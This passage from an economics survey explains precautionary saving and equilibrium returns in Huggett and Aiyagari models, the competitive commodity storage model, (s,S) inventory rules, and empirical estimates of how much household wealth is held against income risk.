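If only one household faced this risk, it would save 3.5 more. When all households face it, the extra capital lowers the return to saving and raises average wages. Both changes weaken the reason to save, so each household saves only 2.1 more. The lower return also puts βR below 1, even though households are as patient as before.

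### How much people want to hold at each return

With an endless horizon, the total that households want to hold can range from nothing to an unlimited amount, depending on the return. Höfer (2025), in *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time*, derives the exact return at or below which nobody holds any savings in the long run. For savers who cannot borrow and whose income is either high or low, it is

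ρ − λ·[(high income / low income)^γ − 1]

where ρ is the yearly rate at which they discount the future and λ is the yearly rate at which people with the high income drop to the low one. Suppose ρ is 4 percent, λ is 5 percent, γ = 2, and income drops from 100 to 80. Marginal utility is then 56 percent higher after the drop. A 5 percent chance of that makes saving worth an extra 2.8 percent a year, so people save nothing if the return is 1.2 percent or less. If income drops to 50 instead, they hold some savings at any return above −11 percent.

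At the other end, desired assets grow without limit as R approaches 1/β. Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem implies that a single saver's wealth cannot settle down at R = 1/β if her income is random enough. Ma and colleagues use a related argument for a whole population. Suppose R equals 1/β and the distribution of wealth is stationary with a finite average. By the Euler equation, each person's marginal utility today is at least what she expects it to be next year. But the population's average marginal utility is the same in both years, so each person's marginal utility today must equal what she expects next year. Any surprise would then spread people's marginal utilities further apart, which cannot happen in a stationary population. Everyone's consumption would therefore have to stay constant forever, which is impossible with risky incomes and finite wealth.

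### Huggett's loan market

In *The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent Incomplete-Insurance Economies*, Huggett (1993) wanted to explain why the average real return on safe assets had been below 1 percent. His model economy has no capital. People can only lend to one another, so their balances must sum to zero, and nobody can owe more than a fixed limit.

In Huggett's 1990 working-paper version, a year has six periods. A person earns 1 per period when employed and 0.1 when unemployed, and unemployment lasts 17 weeks on average. The discount factor is 0.96 a year and γ is 1.5. If everyone received the average income with certainty, the interest rate would be about 4 percent.

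With a debt limit of 4, or about nine months' average income, the interest rate is only about 1.2 percent. With a limit of 2, it is −7.4 percent, so a deposit of 100 is worth 92.6 a year later. An average spell without work costs 1.8 in lost earnings, so under the lower limit a person who starts with no savings can borrow just enough to get through one. She would like to save in case the spell lasts longer, but people's total savings can't exceed what others owe. The rate has to fall until some people are willing to be in debt and the rest are content with small balances.

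Huggett found that looser borrowing limits raise the interest rate and that greater risk aversion lowers it. His explanation for low interest rates therefore depends on how much people can borrow, which he had to assume. He also noted that leaving capital out of his model could matter, since the American capital stock was worth about two and a half years of output.

### Aiyagari's diagram

Aiyagari (1994), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, added precautionary saving and borrowing limits to the standard growth model, in which firms use savings as capital. His diagram has two curves, which show how much capital firms want and how much wealth households want to hold at each rate of return.

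Firms add capital until its marginal product, the output from one more unit, just covers the return they pay and the wear. If owners of capital receive 36 percent of output and 8 percent of the capital wears out each year, as in Aiyagari's calibration, then

capital / yearly output = 0.36 / (R − 1 + 0.08)

Firms therefore want capital worth 3 years of output at a return of 4 percent and 3.9 years at 1.2 percent. In the earlier example with the drop from 100 to 80, households want to hold nothing at 1.2 percent and an unlimited amount as the return approaches 4 percent. The amounts that households and firms want must therefore match at some return between 1.2 and 4 percent, which is below the discount rate.

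The market thus produces the condition βR < 1. If R were at or above 1/β, savers would try to accumulate without limit, and firms would have no use for that much capital at that return. We still have to assume that savers discount the future (β < 1), but no longer that this discounting outweighs the return on saving.

If income per person grows by a factor G each year, the same reasoning leads to growth impatience, which requires R to stay below G^γ/β. With G = 1.02, γ = 2 and β = 0.96, the return must stay below about 8.4 percent.

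### How far the return falls

Aiyagari found that precaution adds little to total saving when risk aversion and earnings risk are moderate and realistic. In his 1993 working paper, it raises the saving rate by less than 3 percentage points. In the published article, however, it raises the rate by 7 to 14 points when earnings are highly variable and persistent.

The formula for capital converts these figures into returns. In an economy without growth, saving only replaces the capital that wears out, so the saving rate is 8 percent of the ratio of capital to output. With β = 0.96, the results are:

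| Increase in the saving rate from precaution | Saving rate | Capital, in years of output | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (income certain) | 23.7% | 3.0 | 4.2% |
| 3 points | 26.7% | 3.3 | 2.8% |
| 7 points | 30.7% | 3.8 | 1.4% |
| 14 points | 37.7% | 4.7 | −0.4% |

Carroll's approximate Euler equation helps explain why the effect is small in some cases and large in others. Without growth, consumption cannot rise on average, so impatience must exactly offset precaution. This puts R below 1/β by roughly (γ²/2) times the variance of consumption growth. With γ = 3, the gap is about 0.2 percentage points if the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth is 2 percent, 1.1 points if it is 5 percent, and 4.5 points if it is 10 percent. People at their borrowing limit widen the gap further.

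Persistent shocks widen the gap because savings absorb little of them, as in Deaton's simulations, so they affect consumption more. The gap grows with the square of that effect.

Savings can matter to individuals even when income risk has only a small effect on total saving. Aiyagari found that building up and running down assets helps people considerably to smooth their consumption. But much of the capital stock would exist without income risk, because firms would want capital worth 3 years of output even at a return of 1/β.

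### Whether there is an equilibrium, and only one

A stationary equilibrium consists of a return and a distribution of wealth that stay the same from year to year. One exists if the two curves are continuous, households want less than firms at low returns, and households want more than firms as R approaches 1/β. Ma and colleagues give this proof for incomes that take finitely many values and in which a good year never worsens the outlook for the next. They also require absolute risk aversion to approach zero as people get richer, which rules out exponential utility.

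There may be more than one equilibrium. If a lower return made households want more assets over some range of returns, their curve would slope the other way there and could cross the firms' curve several times. Höfer proves that this cannot happen when γ is 1 or less and people cannot borrow. For every γ above 1, he constructs an economy with a rare disaster in which a higher return reduces total desired assets.

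Walsh and Young (2025), in *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith*, searched for such cases by solving Aiyagari's model with randomly drawn parameters. Of the 23,673 parameter sets they kept, 250 had three equilibria and the rest had one. All 250 included a state in which a person earns almost nothing. When the return is very low, people who fear that state have to save more to be equally safe, because they can no longer count on interest.

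Multiple equilibria do not seem to be a serious concern for economies like the one in Aiyagari's calibration. Walsh and Young never found them when less than 19 percent of capital wore out each year, and Aiyagari assumed 8 percent. Multiple equilibria also do not weaken the bound on R, since βR is below 1 in each one. But when they exist, the size of the precautionary stock may depend on expectations. In Walsh and Young's main example, a belief that returns will move to another equilibrium can be self-fulfilling.

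Höfer also studies economies in which households hold government bonds instead of private loans or capital. These households' demand for safety can push the real interest rate below the growth rate of the economy, which allows a government to run small deficits permanently. When γ is 1 or less, there is no equilibrium if the deficit is too large. For any chosen number of equilibria, a suitable income process and a small enough deficit can produce at least that many.

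### When more caution means less saving

One might expect more cautious savers always to hold more and push the return lower. Ma and colleagues show that this is not always true. Their savers rank plans by

V = u(c) − (β/θ)·log E[e^(−θV′)]

where V′ is the value of next year's prospects and θ measures sensitivity to risk. As θ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary expected utility. A saver with a higher θ plans as if outcomes with low values were more likely than they are.

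If income draws are independent, a higher θ raises saving and lowers the equilibrium return. If income is persistent, raising θ still has these effects when its starting value is close enough to zero or its new value is large enough. In particular, any positive θ gives a lower return than expected utility (θ = 0) does. At intermediate values, saving can fall as θ rises, contrary to a general result that Bommier and Le Grand published in 2019.

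The counterexample has three periods, with u(c) = √c, β = 0.75 and R = 1. The saver starts with 2.08. In the second period she earns 1 or 1.56, with equal probability. In the third she has a one-in-four chance of earning 1. Otherwise she earns 9 if her second-period income was 1, and 81 if it was 1.56.

| θ | Difference in value between high and low income | Weight she gives to low income | Does she save now? |
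|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.63 | 50% | No |
| 0.69 | 0.84 | 64% | Yes |
| 1.10 | 0.45 | 62% | No |

She saves only if the weight is above 62.5 percent. The high income is attractive mainly because she may later earn 81, but a more cautious saver values that distant possibility less, so the two incomes look more alike to her. Between the last two rows, this effect is stronger than her greater concern about bad outcomes, so she gives the low income less weight and stops saving.

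Ma and colleagues also construct an economy in which total saving falls and the equilibrium return rises for the same reason. Their examples depend on specially chosen incomes, so they disprove the general rule but don't show how often real savers violate it. R is still below 1/β in all of these economies.

### Where the argument stops working

The market can keep βR below 1 only if additional saving lowers the return. Additional saving does not lower the return in a small country that can lend abroad at a fixed world return, so models of such countries, like Carroll and Jeanne's, have to assume that residents are impatient enough. If βR is above 1, residents keep accumulating foreign assets, possibly until they own so much that the country is no longer small and its saving lowers the world return.

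The world as a whole cannot lend to anyone else, so the bound applies again, but the most patient savers determine it. Suppose one group has β = 0.98 and another has β = 0.94. The first group's desired wealth grows without limit as R approaches 1.020, so the equilibrium return must stay below that. βR is then below 0.96 for the second group, whose members hold comparatively little. A patient minority can therefore own most of the wealth while most people are far more impatient than βR < 1 requires.

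A single dominant saver is different because she takes her own effect on the return into account. Suppose she owns all the capital in Aiyagari's economy, faces no risk, and hires workers who do not save. Each unit she adds raises the wages she pays and lowers the return on everything she already owns. With the numbers above, she stops at about a fifth of the capital that many competing savers would hold without risk, where the return is 26 percent. Her capital stock is finite even though her βR is 1.21.

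Her restraint depends on keeping others out, since anyone else who could invest at 26 percent would drive the return down. It also depends on diminishing returns to capital, because if she could invest elsewhere at a fixed return above 1/β, she would have no reason to stop saving.

With constant returns to capital, savers do not lower the return by saving more. Suppose each unit of capital yields 10 percent a year after depreciation, however many units there are. With β = 0.96, βR is 1.056, and with γ = 2 a rich saver's consumption and wealth grow by about 2.8 percent a year without limit.

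In intermediate cases, the marginal product of capital falls as the stock grows but levels off above zero. Ma and colleagues assume that it eventually falls below the rate at which capital wears out, making the net return negative. The stock can stay finite under a weaker condition. If 8 percent of capital wears out each year and the marginal product levels off at 10 percent, the net return levels off at 2 percent. Savers with β = 0.96 can still reach an equilibrium, because they accumulate without limit only at returns of about 4.2 percent or more. If the marginal product leveled off at 13 percent, the net return would never fall below 5 percent, and their wealth would keep growing.

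## Commodity storage and inventories: stocks limited by holding costs

A saver's impatience limits her wealth because holding wealth means putting off consumption. Stocks of goods are costly to keep even if their owner is perfectly patient. Grain spoils, warehouses charge fees, and the money spent on the stock could have earned interest elsewhere. Economists studied how these costs limit grain stocks well before Deaton wrote about savers, and their main equation closely resembles his.

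### The competitive storage model

Gustafson's 1958 US Department of Agriculture bulletin, *Carryover levels for grains*, gave a method for deciding how much grain to carry over from one year to the next. In 1971 Paul Samuelson described the carryover that is best for society. Wright and Williams (1981) point out in *The Economic Role of Commodity Storage* that competing traders who care only about profit would store the same amount.

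Each year brings a random harvest, H. Together with what is left of the old stock, it makes up the amount on hand, x. People consume part of this, and traders store the rest. A trader who stores one unit buys it at today's price, p, and pays a storage fee, k. A share δ of the unit spoils, so 1 − δ is left to sell next year, and the trader discounts the proceeds at the interest rate r. The expected profit is

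(1 − δ)·E[pₜ₊₁]/(1 + r) − pₜ − k

If the profit is positive, traders buy more. This raises today's price and, by adding to next year's supply, lowers the price they expect then. They stop when the expected profit reaches zero. If even the first unit would make a loss, they store nothing. Grain is then scarcer now than people expect it to be next year, but nobody can bring back grain from a future harvest. The price is therefore

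pₜ = max{ P(xₜ), (1 − δ)·E[pₜ₊₁]/(1 + r) − k }

where P(xₜ) is the price at which people would consume everything on hand. Deaton's Euler equation for a saver who cannot borrow has the same form. The price replaces marginal utility, and (1 − δ)/(1 + r) replaces βR.

Traders hold grain only if they expect its price to rise by enough to cover the cost of holding it. *Price convergence in grain markets with seasonal differences* uses this condition to explain why grain prices tend to rise in the months after a harvest.

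### A worked example

Suppose the price equals 200 minus the quantity consumed. This year's harvest is H, next year's will average 100, and people will consume everything that is left next year. There is no interest or spoilage. If traders store I units, today's price is 200 − (H − I) and next year's expected price is 200 − (100 + I). The second must exceed the first by the fee k, which gives

I = (H − 100 − k)/2

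or zero if this is negative. With a harvest of 150, traders store 25 units if storage is free and none if the fee is 50. The table also shows what happens if the only cost is spoilage or interest:

| Cost of holding a unit for a year | Amount stored | Price today | Expected price next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Fee of 20 | 15 | 65 | 85 |
| Fee of 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 percent spoils | 22.1 | 72.1 | 80.1 |
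| 10 percent interest | 21.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 |

### Why stocks have a ceiling

With a storage fee of 20, traders in this example never store more than 80 units, however large the harvest. When they store 80, next year's expected price is 20, which only just covers the fee, so they would expect to lose money on another unit even if they got it for free.

The argument also works over many years. Suppose harvests always lie between 50 and 150, so the price never exceeds 150. Storing a unit for eight years costs 160 in fees, which is more than anyone could sell it for, so traders will never hold a stock that is certain to last eight years. People consume at most 200 a year, even when grain is free, so a stock of 1,600 would certainly last that long, and the actual stock must always be smaller.

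If the only holding cost is 5 percent interest, a very large stock can exist but must shrink. Grain certain to stay in store for 23 years can cost at most 150/1.05²³ today, or about 49. At that price people consume 151 a year, more than the best harvest, so they use up some of the stock whatever the weather.

Spoilage adds a physical limit. If 5 percent of the grain spoils each year and every harvest is 150, the stock approaches 150/0.05 = 3,000 even if nobody eats anything, because annual spoilage then equals the harvest. Kleppe and Oglend (2017), in *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model*, use this formula to set the largest stock their computer calculations cover.

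If holding grain costs nothing, the stock grows without bound as the horizon lengthens, like the assets of Schechtman's saver.

### How much traders usually hold

Typical stocks are far below these ceilings. Wright and Williams simulated 10,000 years of a market in which the harvest averages 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and the only holding cost is interest of 5 percent. A 1 percent price rise lowers consumption by only about 0.2 percent. Traders store something whenever more than 99.09 is on hand. Their average stock is 3.4, and they hold nothing in 24.4 percent of years.

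Traders start to store when slightly less than an average harvest is on hand, because the expected price next year is high. With this demand curve, a harvest 5 percent below average raises the price by 29 percent if nobody stores, but one 5 percent above average lowers it by only 22 percent. Uncertainty therefore raises the expected price. Traders will also buy some of the grain after a good harvest next year, which will keep the price from falling as far.

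These small stocks reduce the standard deviation of consumption from 5 to 3. Like the savings of Deaton's consumer, they prevent gluts more reliably than shortages.

If the whole harvest could fail, and the price would then rise without limit, traders would never sell their entire stock, because the expected price would be infinite if they did. Carroll's saver always keeps some savings for the same reason.

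When Wright and Williams let farmers respond to expected prices, storage made production about 10 percent more variable. Farmers plan a smaller crop when a lot of grain is already in store and a larger one when there is none.

### How the model fares on price data

The model predicts that prices usually move gradually, because a good harvest leaves grain in storage that also lowers the next year's price. But when stocks run out, a bad harvest should push the price much higher. Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, found that the model could explain the rare but sharp price spikes in thirteen commodities.

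Autocorrelation, the tendency of high prices to follow high prices and low prices to follow low ones, was harder to explain. In *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics*, Deaton and Laroque (1996) concluded that storage can add a lot of autocorrelation to prices that would otherwise have little, but that it does not account for the amount in the data.

Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2011), in *The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model*, replied that this failure was partly numerical. Deaton and Laroque had calculated the equilibrium price at a few stock levels and interpolated between them. The price function has a kink where storage begins, and a coarse grid blurs it. With a much finer grid, Cafiero and colleagues obtained quite different estimates from the same data. For coffee, copper, jute, maize, palm oil, sugar and tin, the model produced as much autocorrelation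 as the actual prices showed. The estimates for these seven goods favoured a constant storage fee without spoilage. Except for sugar, stocks rarely ran out, so storage could connect prices over many years.

Legrand (2022) replicated the main estimates, although FORRT, which catalogues replications, also records problems with their robustness. Kleppe and Oglend doubt that storage alone can explain all of the autocorrelation. Their version of the model allows supply shocks to persist, and it fits monthly natural gas prices better than three standard statistical models. They estimated it using only prices, yet the stocks it implies match actual gas stocks fairly well. In *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Stochastic Trends in Commodity Prices* (2020), adding a randomly changing trend improves the fit further.

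Tests that use only prices give little direct evidence about the size of stocks. Gouel and Legrand (2021) object that such tests also need restrictive assumptions and cannot recover all of the model's parameters. Legrand and Gouel (2022), in *The Role of Storage in Commodity Markets*, therefore used both quantities and prices. They combined the four most important grains by calorie content and allowed for several kinds of shock, long-run trends and a response from farmers. Their model matches most of the statistics they compared it with, which is better evidence than price-only tests provide that costs and expected prices govern actual stocks.

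### Inventory rules

Firms often hold stocks even when they don't expect the price to rise enough to cover the cost of storage. Wright and Williams leave this out of their model but explain that a small stock is especially useful to firms that need the good at short notice. A mill that runs out of grain has to stop work. Economists call the benefit of having stock on hand the convenience yield. Inventory theory deals with the same problem from the firm's side, where the danger is a shortage rather than a change in price.

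A shop might sell about 1,000 units a year, with sales varying unpredictably from week to week. Each order costs a fixed 20 on top of the price of the goods, so the shop does not want to reorder after every sale. The best rule uses two numbers, s and S. The shop orders only when its stock, including goods already on order, falls to s, and then it orders enough to bring the stock back up to S.

Herbert Scarf proved that an (s, S) policy is optimal over a fixed number of periods. *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory* shows that, with a fixed cost per order and a constant cost per unit, his proof requires only that the expected cost of holding and shortages be convex. Iglehart (1963), in *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*, extended the result to a firm with no final period and found similar results when deliveries take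 time.

The holding cost affects both numbers. The gap between them is roughly the size of an order, Q. The shop places 1,000/Q orders a year and, leaving aside its reserve against shortages, holds Q/2 units on average. If holding a unit for a year costs h, these two costs add up to

20·1,000/Q + h·Q/2

which is lowest when Q = √(2·20·1,000/h). A higher holding cost makes smaller and more frequent orders worthwhile.

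The lower number, s, has to cover demand while the shop waits for a delivery. It equals average demand over that time plus a safety stock:

safety stock = z·σ·√L

Here σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand, L is the delivery time in weeks, and z depends on how often the shop is willing to run out. The square root appears because weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out, so a delivery time four times as long only doubles the safety stock.

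The holding cost enters through z. An extra unit of safety stock costs h a year. It saves the shop a lost sale each time demand during a delivery exceeds the stock. If a lost sale costs 8, the expected saving is 8 times the number of orders a year times the chance of running out during each delivery. The shop should add units until this saving has fallen to h, so the best chance of running out is

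h·Q/(8·1,000)

Suppose σ is 10 and deliveries take four weeks. Using the formula for Q gives approximately these results:

| Yearly cost of holding a unit | Order size | Chance of running out per delivery | Safety stock | Average stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.5% | 39 | 139 |
| 4 | 100 | 5% | 33 | 83 |
| 16 | 50 | 10% | 26 | 51 |

Each time the holding cost quadruples, the order size halves but the safety stock falls by only about a fifth or less. Even at a holding cost of 0.01, the safety stock would be 56, because demand is very unlikely to exceed it. But if holding a unit cost nothing, there would be no best safety stock, since an extra unit would always have some chance of preventing a lost sale.

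### Holding costs as a lower return on saving

A saver can also lose part of her wealth by holding it, for example if she pays a management fee or keeps her wealth in goods or machines that wear out. Losing a fixed share of her assets each year has the same effect as a lower return. With R = 1.02 and a 5 percent loss, each unit she saves is worth 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969 next year.

Carroll and Toche's model, in which a worker may lose her job forever, makes the effect on the wealth target easy to calculate. With logarithmic utility, β = 0.96 and a 5 percent yearly chance of job loss, the formula for the target gives:

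| Share of assets lost each year | R after the loss | Target assets, in years of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.020 | 26.2 |
| 1% | 1.010 | 17.8 |
| 2% | 1.000 | 13.5 |
| 5% | 0.969 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 0.918 | 4.6 |

At a cost of 5 percent, a worker at her target has to use 24 percent of her wage to keep her savings from shrinking. If she loses her job, she consumes 0.30 in the first year instead of 1.07. She accepts less protection because it has become more expensive.

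The effect is smaller for savers who mainly fear temporary losses of income, like those in Carroll's 1992 article. They hold little wealth anyway, so a cost of a few percent of that wealth amounts to little.

A holding cost can matter much more for a patient saver, because it can make the wealth target finite. With β = 0.98 and R = 1.04, βR is 1.019, so the worker would accumulate without limit. Any cost above about 1.9 percent a year brings βR below 1. With a 5 percent cost, her target is 22 years of income.

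Holding costs limit the size of a stock only if they grow with it. Warehouse rent that is the same whether the building is full or empty may deter someone from holding any stock, but it does not make an extra unit more expensive to keep.

### Where the analogy ends

Traders in the storage model hold grain because they expect to sell it at a profit. They are neither prudent nor averse to risk. In the two-period example, their stock depends on next year's average harvest but not on its uncertainty, because the demand curve is a straight line. In Wright and Williams's market, uncertainty raises the stock because the demand curve is convex, just as convex marginal utility makes a saver hold more under uncertainty. The shape of the demand curve reflects consumers' need for grain, and traders respond to it only through the price.

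The reason for the limit also differs. A saver with a wealth target stops accumulating even if the return stays the same. A trader who could always buy at 65, pay a fee of 20 and expect to sell at 90 would gain 5 on every unit and have no reason to stop. Stocks in the model are finite because traders' purchases remove the profit. *Storage Options and Endogenous Commodity Prices in Continuous Time* (2026) contrasts this approach with models of a single storage operator too small to affect prices. Such an operator's stock can be finite only if something else limits it, such as warehouse capacity or a storage cost that rises as the warehouse fills.

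A profit-maximizing firm can behave like a prudent saver. Carroll and Toche suggest that their model could apply to a firm with a risk-neutral manager if losing a line of business would make borrowing more expensive. When the interest rate a firm has to pay rises ever more steeply as its cash runs down, an extra unit of cash is worth much more in a bad year than in a good one, so the firm has a reason to hold a buffer even though its manager does not mind risk.

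## How much wealth households hold against income risk

A bank statement doesn't show how much of a household's savings is there in case its income falls, because the same 10,000 can pay for a spell without work, a new roof or retirement. Economists therefore have to infer precautionary wealth, and their estimates of its share of household wealth range from about 2 percent to more than 60 percent.

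### Two ways of measuring precautionary wealth

One method compares households that face different amounts of income risk. The economist estimates an equation such as

log(wealth) = constant + b·(income risk) + effects of age, education and permanent income

and then calculates how much wealth there would be if everyone faced the same low risk. Suppose three equally large groups of otherwise similar households hold 100, 150 and 200 on average, and the groups with riskier incomes hold more. If every group held 100, total wealth would fall from 450 to 300, so the extra risk accounts for a third of it. This leaves out whatever the safest group holds against its own risk.

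The other method starts from a model of saving over a whole working life, with income risk estimated from survey data. The economist chooses the β and γ that make simulated households behave most like real ones, then solves the model again without income risk. Precautionary wealth is the difference in wealth between the two solutions. This gives a comparison with no income risk at all, but it relies on the model correctly predicting how people would behave without that risk, which nobody has observed.

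### Comparing households

*Earnings Uncertainty and Precautionary Saving* (Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese, 1992) used a 1989 survey that asked people in Italian households how likely they thought various rates of earnings growth were over the coming year. The paper measured risk by the spread of each person's answers and found that precaution accounted for only about 2 percent of net worth. However, because the question covered only one year, the answers provide little information about how long a loss would last, which greatly affects how much people should save.

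Carroll and Samwick's *How Important Is Precautionary Saving?* (1998) estimates that the households it studied would together have held 32 to 50 percent less wealth if they had all faced as little income uncertainty as the safest group. The data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey. Carroll and Samwick solved a saving model to find suitable measures of risk, including one adapted from Kimball's precautionary premium, and then estimated how wealth varies with them. Their 1995 working paper gave a range of 39 to 46 percent.

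In *The Importance of Business Owners in Assessing the Size of Precautionary Savings*, Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues (2010) used data from the same survey for the 1980s and 1990s and analysed business owners separately from everyone else. Precaution against income risk accounted for less than 10 percent of wealth within each group.

Another approach is to ask households directly, as the US Survey of Consumer Finances began doing in 1995 with a question about how much they need in savings for emergencies and other unexpected events. Kennickell and Lusardi (2004), in *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, found that the answers add up to about 8 percent of net worth, or 20 percent of financial wealth. The precautionary motive was especially important to older households and business owners. Kennickell and Lusardi also note that studies using people's own views of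 their income risk, including the Italian one, put precautionary savings at 2 to 8 percent of wealth.

The emergencies in the American question include medical bills and broken boilers, so even the 8 percent is not held entirely against income risk. Fulford (2015), in *The Surprisingly Low Importance of Income Uncertainty for Precaution*, used the same question and found that people who were less certain of their income neither wanted larger emergency savings nor held more liquid savings. Households seemed to worry more about sudden expenses than about unemployment, which few gave as a reason to save.

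### Fitting a model of working life

Gourinchas and Parker (2002), in *Consumption Over the Life Cycle*, took the second approach. They used surveys of about 40,000 American households from 1980 to 1993 to estimate how average consumption and income change with age. They took income risk from the Panel Study and gave it the same form as in Carroll's model. Then they searched for the preferences that best reproduced the consumption profile.

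The best fit had a discount rate of 4.0 to 4.5 percent and a relative risk aversion between 0.5 and 1.4, though the risk aversion estimate varied more with the specification. In the fitted model, households behave like buffer-stock savers when young, then switch between ages 40 and 45 to saving mainly for retirement and bequests. Precautionary saving accounts for 60 to 70 percent of wealth outside pensions.

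This share is so high partly because young households in the model would be in debt if their incomes were certain. A household that has savings of 10 but would owe 30 if its income were certain has precautionary wealth of 40, four times what it owns. A regression on households' actual savings uses the households with the safest incomes as its benchmark, so the benchmark includes such debts only if those households actually borrow.

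Gourinchas and Parker attribute the early buffer to the steep income growth that young people expect, not to unusual impatience. This is an example of growth impatience. With β = 0.96, γ = 1, an interest rate of 3 percent and permanent shocks of 10 percent, the factor for strong growth impatience is 0.970 when income grows by 3 percent a year and 0.999 when it doesn't grow. The same person can therefore have a clear wealth target at 30 and barely have one at 50, by which time retirement gives her a different reason to save.

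Cagetti (2003), in *Wealth accumulation over the life cycle and precautionary savings*, fitted a similar model to median household wealth at each age rather than to average consumption. He also found that precaution drives saving early in life, but in his estimates the median household keeps behaving like a buffer-stock saver into its fifties. His estimated households are less patient and more risk-averse than those of Gourinchas and Parker.

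These estimates depend on several assumed values, including the interest rate. Jørgensen (2021), in *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*, rebuilt Gourinchas and Parker's model to see how much such assumptions matter. He estimated β at 0.944 and γ at 1.86, which is well above their range for γ. Raising the assumed interest rate by 5 percent, for example from 4 to 4.2 percent, lowered the estimate of γ by about 4 percent. But the difference between buffer saving and retirement saving changed by only 0.03 percent at age 30 and 0.6 percent at age 60.

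The split is stable because the estimation has to reproduce the same consumption profile each time. If a higher interest rate makes simulated households save too much, a lower risk aversion γ makes them save less again. The split is therefore more trustworthy than any single estimate of risk aversion, provided the model correctly explains why consumption follows income. That explanation may be wrong, because consumption also rises and falls with family size. Gourinchas and Parker adjust for this, but they acknowledge that too simple an adjustment would attribute effects of having children to precautionary saving.

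Estimates of precautionary wealth also depend on which risks the model includes. *Precautionary Saving Over the Lifecycle* (2004) models households that know their earning power when they start work but learn only in midlife what they will earn in the second half of their careers. With plausible parameter values, precaution adds only 5 to 6 percent to total life-cycle wealth. Households in Gourinchas and Parker's model face new shocks every year rather than one large one, and any year could bring no income at all.

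### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Kennickell and Lusardi's figures of 8 and 20 percent are the same dollars divided by net worth and by financial wealth, respectively. The shares also depend on whether the interest rate can change when the risk is removed. Gourinchas and Parker hold it fixed. In Aiyagari's economy, the return would rise and people would save more for other reasons, partly replacing the lost precautionary saving. In his moderate case, where precaution adds less than 3 percentage points to the saving rate, removing the risk would reduce the capital stock by no more than about a sixth.

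Business owners, rather than differences in definitions, explain the gap between Carroll and Samwick's regressions and those of Hurst and colleagues, which use the same survey. Owners have unusually risky incomes and are unusually rich, but they hold much of their wealth for reasons unrelated to risk, such as needing capital to run the business. Suppose 80 employees with safe incomes hold 100 each, 20 owners with risky incomes hold 500 each, and nobody saves more because of risk. An economist who pools the two groups will find that people with riskier incomes hold more wealth. If he then predicts total wealth with everyone at the employees' level of risk, he will get 10,000 instead of the actual 18,000 and conclude that 44 percent of wealth is precautionary, even though the true share is zero.

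Self-selection into jobs biases estimates of precautionary saving downward. Cautious people save more against any given risk, but they also tend to choose safe jobs. Suppose a cautious person would hold wealth of 100 in a safe job and 200 in a risky one, while a bold person would hold 50 and 100. If the cautious people all take safe jobs and the bold people take risky ones, everybody holds 100. A regression of wealth on income risk would show no effect, although each person would hold twice as much in a risky job as in a safe one.

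Cautious people may choose safe jobs, so measuring precautionary saving requires a group of people who did not choose their level of risk. In *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) used East Germans, who had chosen their occupations under a system in which jobs were generally secure. After reunification in 1990, some of those occupations came with the strong job protection of the German civil service, while others exposed people to unemployment. West Germans had known about this difference when they chose their careers. By comparing the two groups, they concluded that cautious people choose safe jobs to an economically important extent, and that studies that ignore this can underestimate precautionary saving.

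They also found that the sorting reduces total precautionary wealth, since a safe job can take the place of a buffer. In the made-up example, average wealth is 100 with sorting. It would be 112.5 if half of each type were in each kind of job, because some cautious people would then face risk and save heavily against it.

The last problem is that economists can't observe income risk directly. They usually infer it from how much a household's income has moved, but some of those movements were planned, such as a year off to study, and some are survey errors. If half of the variation in measured risk across households is random error, the effect estimated by a simple regression will be only half the true effect. In a fitted model, the same errors can instead lead to an overestimate, because simulated households will save against income changes that never happened.

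### The same saver with different income risk

Even without such errors, quite different descriptions of risk can fit a few decades of survey data. Cheng and Toda (2026), in *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, show how much the choice of description affects saving. They fitted four processes for the persistent part of earnings to data on 4,683 American men aged 30 to 60, recorded every second year from 1996 to 2022 in the Panel Study. All four processes can imply the same variances and correlations between years.

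They then modeled the same saver under each income process. She cannot borrow, and β is 0.96, γ is 2 and R is 1.02. She also receives a transfer of a tenth of average earnings every year, so she always has some income. Because βR is 0.979 and her expected income has no long-run trend, all of her long-run wealth is precautionary, as it is for Deaton's saver.

Cheng and Toda chose the numbers in each process in two ways. Maximum likelihood picks the numbers that make the men's complete earnings histories most probable. Calibration, the more common practice in this field, picks those that best reproduce selected statistics, in this case 70 of them, such as the spread of two-year earnings changes at different ages. The table gives the saver's average assets, in years of average earnings:

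| How the persistent part of earnings changes | Maximum likelihood | Calibration | Range of calibrations that fit almost as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed shocks | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Mostly small shocks, with an occasional large one | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.2–8.2 |
| Normal shocks plus occasional losses that leave a lasting scar | 5.6 | 5.0 | 2.9–7.2 |
| Shocks that get larger as earnings move away from normal | 10.5 | 3.8 | 3.1–9.3 |

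The saver's preferences and the interest rate are the same throughout, yet her average wealth ranges from 1.6 to 10.5 years of earnings. The last column may be the most worrying for anyone estimating precautionary wealth. Within a single process, calibrations that match the 70 statistics about equally well produce wealth estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5 to 3.7. The spread could be larger, because Cheng and Toda looked only at the candidates their search evaluated.

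Two income processes can have the same variances and correlations but different risks for someone whose earnings are already very low. Cheng and Toda adjusted the other three processes to match the variances and correlations of the first. A person earning 5 percent of the average then had a 27 percent chance of earning even less the next year under normal shocks, and a 40 percent chance under the process in the bottom row. But a person earning 20 percent of the average was more likely to recover under the bottom-row process, with a 20 percent chance of reaching half the average within five years, compared with 7 percent under normal shocks. After the adjustment, the four wealth figures lay between 4.2 and 4.8, and the process that had produced the most wealth produced the least.

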